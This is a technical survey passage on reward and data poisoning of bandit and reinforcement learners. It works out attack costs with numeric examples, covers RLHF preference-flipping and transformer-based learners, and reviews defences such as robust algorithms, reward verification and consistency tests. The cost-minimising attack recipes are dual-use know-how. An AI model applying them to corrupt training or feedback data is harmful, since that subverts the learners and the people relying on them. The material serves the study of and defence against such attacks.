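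The cost is proportional to the size of the log only if each arm's share of the records stays the same. A log that UCB1 collected without interference is very unbalanced. In 100,000 rounds, UCB1 picks B at most about 2,300 times on average, so raising B's recorded average to 0.8 costs at most about 690. An attacker can therefore keep the cost low by promoting the rarely picked arm.

### Finding the smallest change

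*Data Poisoning Attacks on Stochastic Bandits*, the source of the online attack ACE, also treats offline poisoning as an optimisation problem. A news site records clicks during the day and updates its bandit at night, and the attacker edits the stored rewards in between. For an epsilon-greedy learner, the attacker solves

minimise the sum of squared reward changes, subject to: target's average ≥ every other arm's average + ξ

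where ξ is a small margin. For UCB, the condition compares scores instead of averages. For Thompson sampling, it limits the probability that another arm wins the next random draw. A solution always exists, because the attacker may change rewards by any amount, and standard software can find it.

All 1,000 simulated attacks succeeded, each on a log of 1,000 rounds with five arms. The researchers measured effort as the square root of the summed squared changes to the rewards, divided by the square root of the summed squared original rewards. This ratio stayed below 10% for epsilon-greedy, 2% for UCB and 5% for Thompson sampling.

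These figures are low partly because the attacker only needs to control the next pick. UCB always picks the arm with the highest score, and each pick shrinks that arm's bonus, so the scores stay close together. A small change to the data can therefore decide the next pick, though it may not decide later ones. The learners also collected the logs themselves, so there were few records to alter for the target arm, which was the worst one.

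The squared measure can also make an attack's cost per record seem to vanish as the log grows. In the balanced log, the attack that minimizes this measure lowers every A reward by 0.15 and raises every B reward by 0.15. The square root of the summed squares is 4.7 for 1,000 records and 47 for 100,000, so it grows like √T, even though the attacker alters every record by the same amount in both cases.

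Ma, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Policy Poisoning in Batch Reinforcement Learning and Control*, prove the corresponding rates for tasks with several steps. Their learner estimates rewards and transition probabilities from T stored records and then computes the best policy, discounting future rewards by γ per step. The smallest summed reward change lies between

½(1 − γ) · shortfall · (fewest records for any state and action)

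and

½(1 + γ) · shortfall · T

where the shortfall is the largest amount, over all states, by which the target action's Q-value trails the best alternative, plus the required margin. In the balanced log with γ = 0, the upper limit for 1,000 records is 150, which is the exact cost. The lower limit depends on the least-recorded action, so it leaves room for the cheap attack on UCB1's log. Measured by the largest single change, the cost doesn't grow with T at all.

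An attacker who can freely set stored rewards can make this learner adopt any policy. The obstacle from the two-state environment, where a wrong action led to a tempting state, no longer applies because the attacker can now change the target's own rewards once instead of in every episode.

### Learners that allow for uncertainty

Some offline learners allow for error in averages over few records. Wu, McMahan and colleagues (2023), in *Reward-Poisoning Attacks on Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, study an attacker who tries to make such learners choose a target action. Each learner considers any average reward within ρ of the recorded one plausible, and ρ shrinks as the number of records grows. The attacker must make the target action's lowest plausible value exceed every alternative's highest plausible value by a margin ι, so the target's recorded average must exceed every alternative's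 by 2ρ + ι.

With one learner and the two treatments, the cost rises from N · (0.2 + ι) to N · (0.2 + ι + 2ρ). The table uses ι = 0.1 and one of the paper's standard choices for ρ, at 95% confidence.

| Records per treatment | ρ | Cost if the learner trusts its averages | Cost if it allows for uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.086 | 150 | 236 |
| 50,000 | 0.0086 | 15,000 | 15,859 |

Uncertainty raises the cost of the attack by more than half in the small log and by about 6% in the large one. It can also make an attack impossible. Wu and colleagues guarantee a solution only when every action has enough records, here at least 19 per treatment. If a combination of state and actions never appears in the data, some learners will not behave as the attacker wants, however the rewards are changed.

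With several agents, the attacker wants the target action to be best for each agent whatever the others do. For each agent and each combination of the others' actions, there is a gap by which the target action falls short of this goal, including the margin and the uncertainty. In a one-step game, the optimal cost is at least the sum of these gaps times the smallest number of records for any combination, and at most the same sum times the largest number. If every combination has N records, the two bounds are equal, and the cost is again N times the required shift.

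The number of combinations makes these attacks expensive. For n agents with A actions each, S states, H steps and rewards between −b and b, Wu and colleagues construct datasets where the cost is at least

N · H · S · n · A^(n−1) · (2b + 2ρ + ι)

if each combination appears at least N times. This grows exponentially with the number of agents, but so does the dataset, which needs at least N · H · S · A^n records to cover every combination. If each combination appears exactly N times, the minimum average change per stored reward is (2b + 2ρ + ι)/A, whatever the number of agents.

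### How much damage a small share can do

The results so far concern learners that treat the data as accurate or allow only for random error. A learner designed for corrupted data limits the damage in proportion to the share of corruption. *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation* (2023) describes a learner whose additional loss in a linear MDP is of order d · ζ/n, where d is the number of features, ζ the total corruption and n the size of the dataset. The bound requires data that cover the environment well. Under this bound, an attacker who wants the same damage from a dataset a hundred times larger needs a hundred times as much corruption.

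Some damage is unavoidable, however. *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) proves that an attacker who corrupts a share ε of the records can force a loss of order H · d · ε on any learner in some linear MDP. Corrupting a fixed share of the records therefore remains harmful however large the dataset is.

The same proportionality appears when developers fine-tune language models on comparisons in which people choose the better of two answers. According to *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, earlier work by Nika and colleagues showed that the number of fake comparisons an attacker needs to add grows linearly with the size of the original dataset.

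The paper itself studies an attacker who reverses existing choices. Training stops where the gradient, a vector of slopes of the training loss, is zero. Reversing one choice shifts the gradient by a fixed vector of length at most 2β, where β is a training setting, so to install a target policy exactly the attacker needs at least

(length of the original gradient at the target policy)/(2β)

reversals. The gradient is a sum over comparisons plus a fixed term, so with more data of the same kind this minimum grows roughly in proportion to the dataset. The proof covers a simple class of policies rather than full neural networks. Even unlimited reversals may fail, because the attacker can only use the comparisons already in the dataset.

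### Fake records during learning

On a review platform, posting fake reviews is more realistic than overwriting genuine ones. Fake reviews have to fit the rating scale, and a large burst of them may trigger a filter. But a fake user can rate any item at any time, while an attacker who edits rewards has to wait until the learner picks the arm whose reward they want to change. Zeng and colleagues (2025) model such an attacker, who occasionally adds records with valid rewards for any arm.

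Their attack on UCB waits until the learner has tried a non-target arm log T/δ₀² times, where δ₀ is a setting the attacker chooses. It then adds records with the lowest possible reward until the arm's average falls to a threshold, which lies 3σδ₀ below the target's average, minus an allowance for estimation error. The number of fake records for the arm is

(arm's average − threshold)/(threshold − lowest reward) · log T/δ₀²

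The learner can't choose an arm with n records again before round exp(n · δ₀²). At the time of the attack, exp(n · δ₀²) already equals T, so the learner never returns to the arm.

Suppose the attacker knows B's mean of 0.5 and needs no allowance for error. With σ = 0.5 and δ₀ = 0.2, the threshold is 0.2. In a run of a million rounds, the attacker waits for 346 tries of A and then adds 865 records with a reward of 0. In a run of a hundred million, it waits for 461 tries and adds 1,153 records. With K arms, the number of added records is of order K log T.

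The theorem requires the target's mean to exceed the lowest reward by more than three times the estimation error after a single try, plus 3σδ₀. With two arms, σ = 0.5 and a 5% chance of failure, three times that error is 4.7, so no target can meet the condition if rewards range from 0 to 1. The guarantee therefore applies only to much less noisy rewards, although the attack can work even when the condition isn't met.

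Zeng and colleagues also split the records into small batches, separated by pauses short enough that the learner doesn't return to the arm in between. The bound on the total number of records stays the same. In simulations with ten films from the MovieLens ratings database and σ = 0.5, the learner picked the least popular film in 99.68% of a million rounds, whether the attacker added the records all at once or in batches of ten. When the attacker added the same fake records at random times, the learner picked that film in 0.02% of rounds.

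The N·d calculation probably explains this difference. A few hundred zeros can sharply lower the average reward of an arm with 346 genuine records, but they barely change the average of an arm that the learner has already picked 300,000 times.

Genuine feedback that arrives without a recommendation also weakens the attack. Suppose customers post one unprompted review of A every 100 rounds, or 10,000 in a million rounds. To keep the average of these reviews at 0.4 instead of 0.7, the attacker must add 7,500 reviews of 0, and this number grows linearly with the number of rounds. Zeng and colleagues note that the cost stays sublinear if unprompted reviews arrive at a sublinear rate, but may become linear if they arrive at a constant rate.

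### Fake records before deployment

Platforms often give a new bandit learner a log of past choices and rewards, known as a warm start, so that it wastes fewer rounds on poor options. In *Beyond Reward Suppression*, Zeng and colleagues consider an attacker who can add valid records to this log but loses all access when the learner goes live. The attacker has seen the clean log and knows the learning algorithm and T, which here counts both the log and the live rounds. The cost is the number of fake records. For UCB, the attacker's goal is that, with high probability, the learner picks the target in every live round.

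The attacker has to prepare for the whole run in advance. The exploration bonuses of rival arms keep growing with log T, so each rival needs enough records to keep its bonus small. If the attacker promotes the target with fake high rewards, the genuine rewards gradually dilute them.

When the target's mean is well above the lowest reward, it needs hardly any promotion. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the target's mean is μ. The attacker gives each rival n records with a reward of 0, so its average is close to 0 and its score close to its bonus. The bonus stays below μ until the end if

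3σ√(log T/n) < μ, and so n > 9σ² log T/μ²

With K − 1 rivals, the total is of order K log T for a fixed μ.

To keep the number of added records small, the attacker has to know that μ is large enough. The construction of Zeng and colleagues uses a cautious estimate of μ, the target's average in the clean log minus twice the estimation error. With two arms, σ = 0.5 and a 5% chance of error, a target with a recorded average of 0.5 needs more than about 115 clean records before this estimate rises above 0. With fewer, the construction treats the target's mean as 0 and adds far more records than necessary.

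### Why two thirds of the records promote the target

Suppression alone is impractical when the target's mean is close to 0. If μ = 0.001 and σ = 0.5, the attacker would need 31 million fake records for each rival in a run of a million rounds, so they also have to promote the target. Let r be the level at which the attacker wants to keep the target's average until training ends.

1. Promotion: the target will collect almost T genuine rewards close to 0. To keep its average at r, the attacker needs about T · r fake records with a reward of 1.
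2. Suppression: each rival's bonus has to stay below r, which takes 9σ² log T/r² records per rival, or c/r² in total, where c = 9σ²(K − 1) log T.

The total cost is therefore about

T · r + c/r²

A higher r makes promotion more expensive and suppression cheaper. The sum is smallest when its derivative, T − 2c/r³, is zero, which gives r = (2c/T)^(1/3). Then T · r = 2c/r², so the attacker spends twice as much on promotion as on suppression. The total is

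(3/2) · T · r = (3/2) · (2c)^(1/3) · T^(2/3)

which is of order T^(2/3) · (K log T)^(1/3). Near the best r, raising it by 1% adds 1% to the promotion cost and saves about 2% of the suppression cost. The two amounts balance only if promotion costs twice as much.

The table gives the leading terms for ten arms and σ = 0.5.

| T | Target's mean is 0.5 | Target's mean is close to 0 | Of these, records promoting the target |
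|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁶ | 1,119 (0.11%) | 123,600 (12%) | 82,400 |
| 10⁸ | 1,492 (0.0015%) | 2.9 million (2.9%) | 2.0 million |
| 10¹⁰ | 1,865 (0.00002%) | 68 million (0.68%) | 45 million |

The mean has to be closer to 0 as T grows. The threshold is of order (K log T/T)^(1/3), which is about 0.05 for ten arms and a million rounds, ignoring constants.

When the target's mean is far below this boundary, no attack of this type can do better by more than a vanishing fraction. The target must have the highest score in the last round. By then, genuine rewards have diluted its fake ones, so its average can't be much above the number of promoting records divided by T. A rival's average can't be negative, so its bonus alone must be smaller than the target's score. Every successful attack must therefore meet the two requirements in the derivation, and Zeng and colleagues prove that any attack close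 to the minimum cost must devote about two thirds of its records to the target.

This reverses the usual advice for online attackers, which is to leave the target alone, and it fits better with how review fraud works. The researchers cite a study of Amazon sellers who recruited reviewers through private Facebook groups and refunded their purchases in return for five-star reviews.

The share of fake records used for promotion depends on how the learner explores. Thompson sampling's random spread shrinks with the number of records at the same rate as UCB's bonus, so the corresponding attack also uses two thirds of its fake records for promotion. Fake records can't reduce epsilon-greedy's exploration. If a rival gets up to E exploratory tries, the attacker needs about E/r zeros to keep the rival's average below r even if all those tries give a reward of 1. The attack then needs T · r + (K −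 1) · E/r fake records in total, which is smallest when the two terms are equal.

When exploration shrinks in proportion to 1/t, the number of fake records used to attack epsilon-greedy grows like √(TK log T). With K = 10 arms and T = 1,000,000 rounds, a typical exploration schedule gives about 30,600, a quarter of the number for UCB. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the epsilon-greedy attack allows exploratory picks of other arms and assumes that the attacker supplies the entire log.

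### The size of the clean log

The rates for UCB are derived assuming that the number of clean records for each arm stays fixed as T grows. This makes poisoning the stored data much easier, because the attacker has almost no existing evidence to outweigh. The next table applies the construction's formula to the two treatments over a million rounds, assuming the attacker knows that B's mean is 0.5.

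| Clean records for A, averaging 0.7 | Fake records for A |
|---|---|
| 5 | about 130 |
| 500 | about 550 |
| 50,000 | about 22,200 |

When there are few clean records, nearly all the fake ones go toward shrinking A's exploration bonus. When there are many, the bonus is already small, and the cost becomes proportional to the number of clean records. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that a larger clean log could change the minimum cost and the best way to divide it, but they leave this case unresolved.

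### The experiment with film ratings

Zeng and colleagues tested the attack on MovieLens data, counting ratings of four stars or more as a reward of 1 and all others as 0. The target was *Glitter*, which had 11 positive ratings out of 669, a mean reward of 0.016. The alternatives were the most-rated films, and each film started with five clean records.

After the attack, UCB picked *Glitter* in every live round of every run, for all the training lengths and numbers of films tested. The earlier attack, which sets rivals' rewards to 0 during training, had a much higher cost and left nearly half of the picks to other films. As T increased, the number of fake records approached the predicted minimum, and the target's share of them approached two thirds. The warm-start attack also made Thompson sampling pick *Glitter* in every live round, although with the smallest number of films tested it had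 a higher cost than setting rivals' rewards to 0.

For ten films and a million rounds, the formula gives about 123,600 fake records. They make up 12% of the run but more than 99.9% of the warm-start log, which has only 50 genuine records. About 82,400 of them are positive ratings for a film that has 669 ratings in the database. An operator who looked at the log before deployment would almost certainly notice them, but the learner in the experiment uses every record it receives without checking it.

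## Learners and detectors that raise the cost

Most of the learners described so far treat every reward as genuine. A learner can instead allow for a certain amount of tampering, but it then has to explore longer. How much tampering it can withstand depends on whether the attacker chooses each change before or after the learner picks an arm.

### Before or after the pick

*Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions* (Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme, 2018) introduced a model in which the adversary must act before the learner draws an arm. In each round, the learner sets the probability of drawing each arm. The adversary sees these probabilities and the rewards that all the arms would give, and can change any of the rewards. The total corruption is the same quantity as Niss and Tewari's budget, so it includes changes to arms that the learner doesn't draw. The attacks by Jun and colleagues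 use a different model, in which the attacker sees the chosen arm and its reward before deciding on a change.

An attacker who sees each pick before changing the reward is stronger, because random picks no longer protect the learner. Suppose a learner picks option A at random in 1% of 10,000 rounds, and an attacker can subtract a total of 30 from A's rewards. An attacker who must act before the pick can subtract 0.003 in every round, which lowers A's recorded average by 0.003. Subtracting 0.3 in each of 100 rounds works no better, because the learner picks A in only about one of them. An attacker who sees the picks can subtract 0.3 from each of the 100 rewards that the learner records for A, which lowers the average by 0.3.

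The weaker model gives UCB1 no extra protection, because UCB1 doesn't pick arms at random and the adversary knows which one comes next. The model also fits some of its intended applications imperfectly. In one example from Lykouris and colleagues, a bot runs searches to trigger an advertisement and then doesn't click, so that a competitor's advertisement looks better. The bot can see the advertisement before it decides whether to click.

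### Wider confidence bounds

Active arm elimination is a relative of UCB that tries all remaining arms in turn and permanently drops any arm whose average is clearly too low. Corrupting about the first log T rounds can make it drop the best arm, and it never recovers. Lykouris and colleagues therefore widen its margin of error. A total change of C can't move the average of n rewards by more than C/n, so the learner uses the allowance

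√(log(2KT/δ)/n) + C/n

where δ is the accepted probability of failure. It drops an arm only if the arm's average trails the best one by more than twice this allowance.

The limit of C/n holds whether or not the attacker sees the pick. *Stochastic Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks* therefore applies the same learner to the stronger attacker and proves that it drops an arm with gap Δ after at most

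64 log(2KT/δ)/Δ² + 8C/Δ

tries. Each try adds Δ to the regret, so the manipulation adds at most 8C per arm, or an amount of order KC in total. The original analysis had an extra factor of 1/Δ in this term.

In the two-arm example, suppose the operator sets C to 3,320, the limit on the cost of the drag-down attack against UCB1 over a million rounds. With δ = K/T, the learner tries B at most about 178,000 times under any attack that costs no more than C, so its regret is at most about 35,600. UCB1's regret under the drag-down attack is nearly 200,000.

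No learner can avoid a loss of order KC. The proof uses K arms, one of which gives a small reward while the others give nothing. The attacker changes each positive reward to 0 until its budget C runs out. To find the good arm, the learner has to try every arm often enough to exhaust the budget if that arm were the good one. With ten arms, the learner loses about 4C for some placement of the good arm.

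### Random sampling

The learner must know C to set the wider bounds. Lykouris and colleagues avoid this by running about log T copies of arm elimination. In each round, the learner selects copy ℓ with probability 2^(−ℓ). A copy that runs in one round out of C receives, on average, a total corruption of at most 1, so it can treat its rewards as almost genuine. When a copy drops an arm, all copies that run more often drop it too. The regret bound grows linearly with C, but C is multiplied by K, by logarithms and by a sum of 1/Δ over the inferior arms.

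Gupta, Koren and Talwar (2019), in *Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions*, reduce this term to KC with a learner called BARBAR. It works in epochs of increasing length. It estimates the gap between each arm and the best arm using only the previous epoch's rewards, then picks arms at random with probability proportional to 1/gap². It still occasionally picks arms that look bad, so it can correct mistaken estimates.

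Gupta and colleagues use large constants. With these and a 1% chance of failure, BARBAR would pick B about 400,000 times in a million rounds of the two-arm example, even if nobody interfered. Its guarantee becomes useful only in much longer runs.

Both learners' guarantees assume that the adversary doesn't know which arm the learner pulls. *Stochastic Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks* points out that they don't apply to an attacker who does. Most extensions of this work keep the weaker adversary. Earlier extensions cover pairwise comparisons and groups of learners, and *Cascading Bandits Robust to Adversarial Corruptions* (2025) adds a model of search results.

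### Discounting extreme rewards

A learner can also ignore suspicious-looking rewards. One version of Niss and Tewari's robust UCB discards a fixed share of the highest and lowest rewards for each arm before averaging. Suppose A's ratings are spread evenly between 0.6 and 0.8 and an attacker sets 10% of them to 0. The plain average falls from 0.7 to 0.63. Discarding 10% at each end removes all the zeros and gives an average of 0.69.

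This doesn't help against the drag-down attack, which lowers all of A's rewards by the same amount and leaves no outliers. It also fails if rewards can only be 0 or 1, because a false 0 looks exactly like a genuine one.

### The budget the learner has to know

The learner with wider bounds can also achieve a regret of order √(KT) + KC for every bandit at once, ignoring logarithms. Under this guarantee, regret is linear only if C is of order T/K. This seems to contradict the argument that links low regret to low-cost attacks, because an attacker can steer a learner whose regret is √(KT) at a cost of the same order, which is sublinear.

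The learner receives C as a setting, and its wider bounds make it keep trying inferior arms even if every reward is genuine. Its regret without an attack can therefore be of order √(KT) + KC rather than √(KT). By the low-regret argument, the cost of steering it is then also higher.

The next table shows this for the two-arm example over a million rounds. It assumes that recorded averages equal their means and that the attacker reports 0 for every try of A until the learner drops it.

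| Budget the learner allows for | Tries of B without an attack | Regret without an attack | Cost of making it drop A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,800 | 570 | 320 |
| 1,000 | 16,900 | 3,400 | 3,900 |
| 3,320 | 44,400 | 8,900 | 11,200 |
| 10,000 | 118,000 | 23,700 | 31,100 |

Allowing for an attack budget of 3,320 raises the cost of this attack by a factor of 35 but also multiplies the regret without an attack by nearly 16. If the attacker exceeds the budget, the guarantee no longer applies and regret can be linear. The budget is therefore "known" only in the sense that the operator has chosen a valid upper limit, and nobody needs to have measured the attack.

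A learner that doesn't know the attacker's budget C has to perform well both with and without an attack. Suppose its regret is at most of order T^α + C^β. Without an attack, its regret is at most of order T^α, so an attacker with a budget of order T^α can force linear regret. The bound therefore holds only if (T^α)^β is at least of order T, which requires β ≥ 1/α. If the learner's regret without an attack is of order √T, the attack term in its bound must grow at least as fast as C².

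*Stochastic Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks* gives a learner that matches this limit. The learner trains in phases, doubling the phase length and halving the attack budget it allows for each time. While this allowance exceeds the attacker's true budget C, the learner keeps the best arm. In later phases it may drop that arm, but those phases are long enough that the attacker can hide only a small difference between arms. The first phase in which the learner may drop the best arm has length of order T/C, so the hidden difference is at most of order KC²/T, which adds up to order KC² over T rounds.

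Another method runs several learners with different budget settings and gradually favors the ones that perform well. For each regret bound, the next table gives the smallest C that could cause linear regret with ten arms, ignoring constants and logarithms.

| Is C known? | Regret bound | C needed for linear regret | T = 10⁶ | T = 10⁸ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | √(KT) + KC | T/K | 100,000 | 10,000,000 |
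| Yes | √(KTC) | T/K | 100,000 | 10,000,000 |
| No | √(KT) + KC² | √(T/K) | 316 | 3,162 |
| No | √(KC) · T^(2/3) | T^(2/3)/K | 1,000 | 21,544 |
| No | KC · √T | √T/K | 100 | 1,000 |

The guarantees in the rows for known C are much weaker than they look, because an operator who wants to withstand a budget of order T/K has to set C that high, which makes the regret bound linear in T even without an attack. The learner with the T^(2/3) bound withstands more manipulation than the one with the KC² bound, in exchange for a higher regret bound when C is small.

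This trade-off follows from the lower bound in *Stochastic Linear Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks*, which is precise for two arms. If a learner guarantees regret of at most R over T rounds without an attack, and R is no more than T/16, an attacker with a budget of 2R can force linear regret in some environment. For example, if the learner guarantees regret of at most 1,000 over a million rounds, a budget of 2,000 is enough.

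This trade-off disappears when the attacker must choose its corruption before seeing the learner's pick. BARBAR's regret without corruption is of order log² T, and its bound becomes linear in T only when corruption reaches order T/K, even though BARBAR doesn't know the total corruption C. If the attacker sees the pick first, no learner can guarantee regret of the form a power of log T plus a power of C.

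*Stochastic Linear Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks* also studies learners that receive a varied context before each choice. In this setting, a greedy learner, which never explores on purpose, is robust without knowing the attack budget C. This is probably because the changing contexts supply the information it would otherwise get by exploring, and an attacker can't cut that off by making one arm look bad.

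### Checking a few rewards

No learner can withstand unlimited tampering if it sees only altered rewards, so Rangi and colleagues (2021) let the learner verify some rewards, for example through a secure channel or an audit. Each check reveals the true reward for that round.

Their simplest method, Secure-ETC, verifies every reward while it explores. Once it has identified the best arm with an error probability of 1/T, where T is the number of training rounds, it picks that arm for the remaining rounds and ignores all further rewards, so altering them has no effect. The expected number of verifications and the expected regret are both of order log T, with constants that grow as the gaps between arms shrink.

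If the operator knew that the gap was 0.2, about 345 verified tries of each treatment would be enough for a million rounds, and about 460 for a hundred million. A learner that doesn't know the gap needs more, but the number still grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds, T. Rangi and colleagues also prove that it can't grow much more slowly, because with fewer than about (log T)^(1−α) verified tries, for any α between 0 and 1, some attack prevents the learner from achieving logarithmic regret.

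Secure-ETC has a small chance of exploring until the end of training, so the paper also offers a version of UCB with the same rates. Neither algorithm needs any assumption about the attacker's budget. The main requirement is that the checks are reliable, because an audit that rereads the altered record would be useless.

A fixed number of checks gives weaker protection if the gap between arms can be arbitrarily small. With K arms, T rounds and N checks, a learner facing an attacker with no budget limit has regret at least on the order of T · √(K/N) in the worst environment. For two arms, a million rounds and 10,000 checks, this is about 14,000, ignoring constants.

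Secure-BARBAR combines random sampling with a limited number of checks, which it uses to keep each arm's recorded average close to the average of its verified rewards. With 2,500 checks of an arm and a 5% chance of error, the permitted difference is 0.027 plus a sixteenth of the arm's estimated gap. For a fixed number of arms, regret is at most of order C or T/√N, whichever is smaller, where N is the number of checks. This guarantee covers attackers who must act before seeing which arm the learner picks. Rangi and colleagues outline an extension to attackers who see the pick first, but it requires knowing C in advance, and they leave the case of unknown C open.

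### Testing whether rewards are consistent

An operator can also look for false rewards instead of tolerating them. *Stealthy Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandits* (Wang, Wang and Wang, 2024) uses a test of homogeneity, which checks whether all of an arm's rewards could come from one distribution. After each try, the learner draws an interval of β(n) on either side of the arm's average so far, where β(n) is the error bound from Jun and colleagues' attack. If no single value lies in all of an arm's intervals, the learner raises an alarm. The probability that it ever raises a false alarm is at most δ.

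This test easily detects Jun and colleagues' attack, which leaves an arm's first reward alone and then makes large cuts to later ones. The first reward also limits undetected attacks in general. Suppose the learner's first pull of A gives reward r. The interval around every later average for A must overlap r ± β(1), so in the long run the attacker can't push A's average below r − β(1). If r − β(1) is above the target's true mean, A keeps looking better than the target. Wang and colleagues prove that in this case, an undetected attack on UCB1 or epsilon-greedy almost certainly fails or has a linear cost.

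If r − β(1) is below the target's mean, an attacker can keep A's average as low as the test allows. Against UCB1 and epsilon-greedy, this attack succeeds with high probability at a cost of order log T, and the probability of detection is at most δ. Whether the test protects the learner therefore depends partly on chance.

In the two-arm example with δ = 0.05 and normally distributed rewards, a noise level of σ = 0.1 gives β(1) = 0.31. The test offers protection only if A's first reward is above 0.81, which happens about 13% of the time. With σ = 0.5, that reward would have to be above 2.06, which is impossible if rewards lie between 0 and 1.

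The test also misses the oracle attack, which subtracts 0.3 from every reward for A, starting with the first. The altered rewards all come from one distribution, so the attack passes the test at its usual cost. The test mainly hinders attackers who have to learn the target's mean before they know how much to subtract.

In simulations with 10 and 30 arms, the test usually caught Jun and colleagues' attack early, while the new attack ran undetected to the end. The researchers stopped counting target picks once the alarm went off, and they don't say how the learner should respond. They also construct a learner that makes few inferior picks but that a stealthy attacker can almost always steer, so the protection doesn't extend to every good learner. In practice, ratings may also fail the test without any attack if quality really changes, for example when building work next door makes a restaurant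 less pleasant.

### Learners trained against attackers

In *Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks*, Sasnauskas, Yalın and Radanović (2026) train a neural network to cope with false rewards instead of designing a rule by hand. They start from the Decision-Pretrained Transformer (DPT), which reads a record of past actions and rewards and predicts the best next action. Once deployed, the network has fixed weights and adapts to a new task only through this record, so an attacker can poison its learning by altering the recorded rewards.

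The researchers add a stage of adversarial training:

1. They sample 200 tasks and assign a separate attacker to each.
2. Each attacker learns to lower the network's true reward and pays a penalty for exceeding its budget.
3. The network learns to predict the best action from the poisoned record, using correct answers that the researchers supply.
4. Attackers and network repeat this for 20 rounds of training.

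The main experiment uses bandits with five arms, mean rewards between 0 and 1, and runs of 500 picks. Each attacker chooses a fixed amount to add to each arm's reward, and the altered reward replaces the true one in 40% of picks. The budget of 3 limits the square root of the summed squares of the five amounts. It doesn't limit the total change over training, which grows linearly with the length of the run and comes to about 120 over 500 picks. The table gives each learner's average regret, and the second column shows the regret against attackers trained against that learner. AT-DPT is the adversarially trained network.

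| Learner | No attack | Attack trained against it | Random changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| AT-DPT | 13.0 | 24.2 | 38.7 |
| DPT | 11.5 | 59.4 | 37.2 |
| Thompson sampling | 8.7 | 94.3 | 34.2 |
| Robust Thompson sampling, tuned | 10.2 | 92.5 | 33.9 |
| UCB | 16.0 | 88.1 | 38.1 |
| UCB with extreme rewards discarded | 15.8 | 82.5 | 31.8 |

AT-DPT performed by far the best under trained attacks but the worst under random ones, so it had learned to resist a particular kind of manipulation. It coped well with larger changes of that kind. When trained against an attack budget of 1, it had a regret of 28.5 at a budget of 3 and 34.9 at a budget of 5.

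Attackers that adapted to the learner's past behavior did more harm, raising regret to 88.1 for a network trained against fixed changes. Training against adaptive attackers reduced this to 37.1, but the resulting network had a regret of 21.3 without an attack.

A theoretical safety margin can also greatly increase regret in a short run. In tests with 10% of rewards poisoned, Sasnauskas and colleagues set robust Thompson sampling to the actual level of corruption, as its theory recommends. Its regret was about 94 under most attacks, compared with about 28 for ordinary Thompson sampling. Without any attack, the figures were 84 and 9. The version in the table uses a much smaller setting that the researchers found by tuning.

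AT-DPT can do better than the worst-case bounds because it is trained on the kinds of tasks it will face. Sasnauskas and colleagues suggest that it can discount rewards that would be implausible in any of its training tasks. In a grid with two goals, it earned an average reward of 242 per episode under the attack trained against it, compared with 144 for DPT. Without an attack, AT-DPT earned 267 and DPT 307.

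The method has no proven guarantee, because nobody has shown that the training reaches a stable balance between network and attackers. It also requires clean tasks and correct answers during training. The experiments use runs of a few hundred steps and a fixed share of poisoned rewards, so they don't show how the cost of steering such a learner grows with time.

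## Attack costs measured in deep learning agents and language models

No general regret theorem covers neural networks, so researchers have to measure attack costs by training networks under attack. Measuring how the cost grows with training time requires runs of different lengths. Many experiments instead fix the length and vary the share of poisoned data, which shows how much tampering is needed to do harm at that length but not whether a run ten times as long would need ten times as much.

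### Rewards in deep reinforcement learning

In *Efficient Reward Poisoning Attacks on Online Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Xu, Zeng and Singh (2022) attacked six learning algorithms on eight simulated control tasks. Two were versions of DQN, which trains a network to estimate Q-values. The other four, including PPO and SAC, train a network to choose actions directly. Training lasted 80,000 to 600,000 steps, and the attacker could change rewards at only a small share of them. The attacker also didn't know which algorithm the learner used.

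The researchers allowed large individual changes. They divided the difference between the best and worst episode totals by the length of the longest episode, then allowed single changes of 3.3 to 6.7 times the result, depending on the task. They also capped the total change per episode. According to the text, this cap never exceeds the difference between the best and worst totals, but the listed values are twice this difference in MountainCar and 1.25 times in Acrobot.

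The table shows the two most severe results, averaged over ten runs. Each score under attack is for the best policy the learner found at any point in training, and both scores are the lowest the task allows.

| Task | Steps in training | Rewards the attacker could change | Best score known for the task | Score under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MountainCar | 80,000 | 3,200 (4%) | about −100 | −200 |
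| Acrobot | 80,000 | 1,600 (2%) | about −100 | −500 |

The MountainCar attack could change a larger share of the reward than of the steps. Every genuine reward there is −1 and a single change could be as large as 2.5, so 3,200 changes could add up to 8,000, a tenth of all the reward in training. The budget also leaves out the attacker's preparation. To find out which actions to penalise, the attacker trained their own policy on the same task for as many steps as the learner. Attacks that didn't need this training worked in most cases, but each failed for one or two combinations of task and learner. Changing rewards at random steps had little effect.

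Xu and colleagues varied the share of altered steps but kept the length of training fixed for each task, so their main results don't show how the number of altered steps grows with training time. In a further experiment on MountainCar, they removed the limit on the number of changes, set each change to 10, and counted the altered steps in successive blocks of training. The count fell towards zero, as the low-regret argument predicts for a learner that settles on behaviour the attacker leaves alone. This is some support for the theory, but it comes from a single task, and the count would fall whether the total grew like log T or √T.

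These experiments are more than four years old. The 2026 experiments on linear MDPs, described earlier, tracked how the cost grew during training, while those on in-context learners, also described earlier, used runs of fixed length.

### Altered context in neural bandits

In *An Adversarial Nested Bandit Approach for Neural Contextual Bandits*, Telikani and Gandomi (2026) study an attacker who changes the context before the learner chooses. The learners use neural networks to predict the reward of each of ten options. The attacker sees the contexts and choices but not the rewards, and may shift each context feature by at most 0.3.

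The standard budget allows attacks in 4% of rounds, or 200 of 5,000. The paper defines the budget as the summed size of the changes across all options, but the algorithm subtracts 1 for each attacked round. If the attacker shifted the features of all ten options by 0.3, the attack would use 3 per attacked round under that definition, or 600 over 200 attacked rounds.

According to the paper, the attack pays off, meaning that it costs the learner more than ordinary learning would, if

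number of attacks > c · √(T log T) / (margin − estimation error)

where c is an unspecified constant and the estimation error comes from the attacker's model of the learner. For 5,000 rounds, √(T log T) is about 206. With c = 1 and the largest possible margin of 1, the standard budget of 200 would fall just short. For a million rounds, the requirement would be about 3,700 attacks, or 0.37% of rounds.

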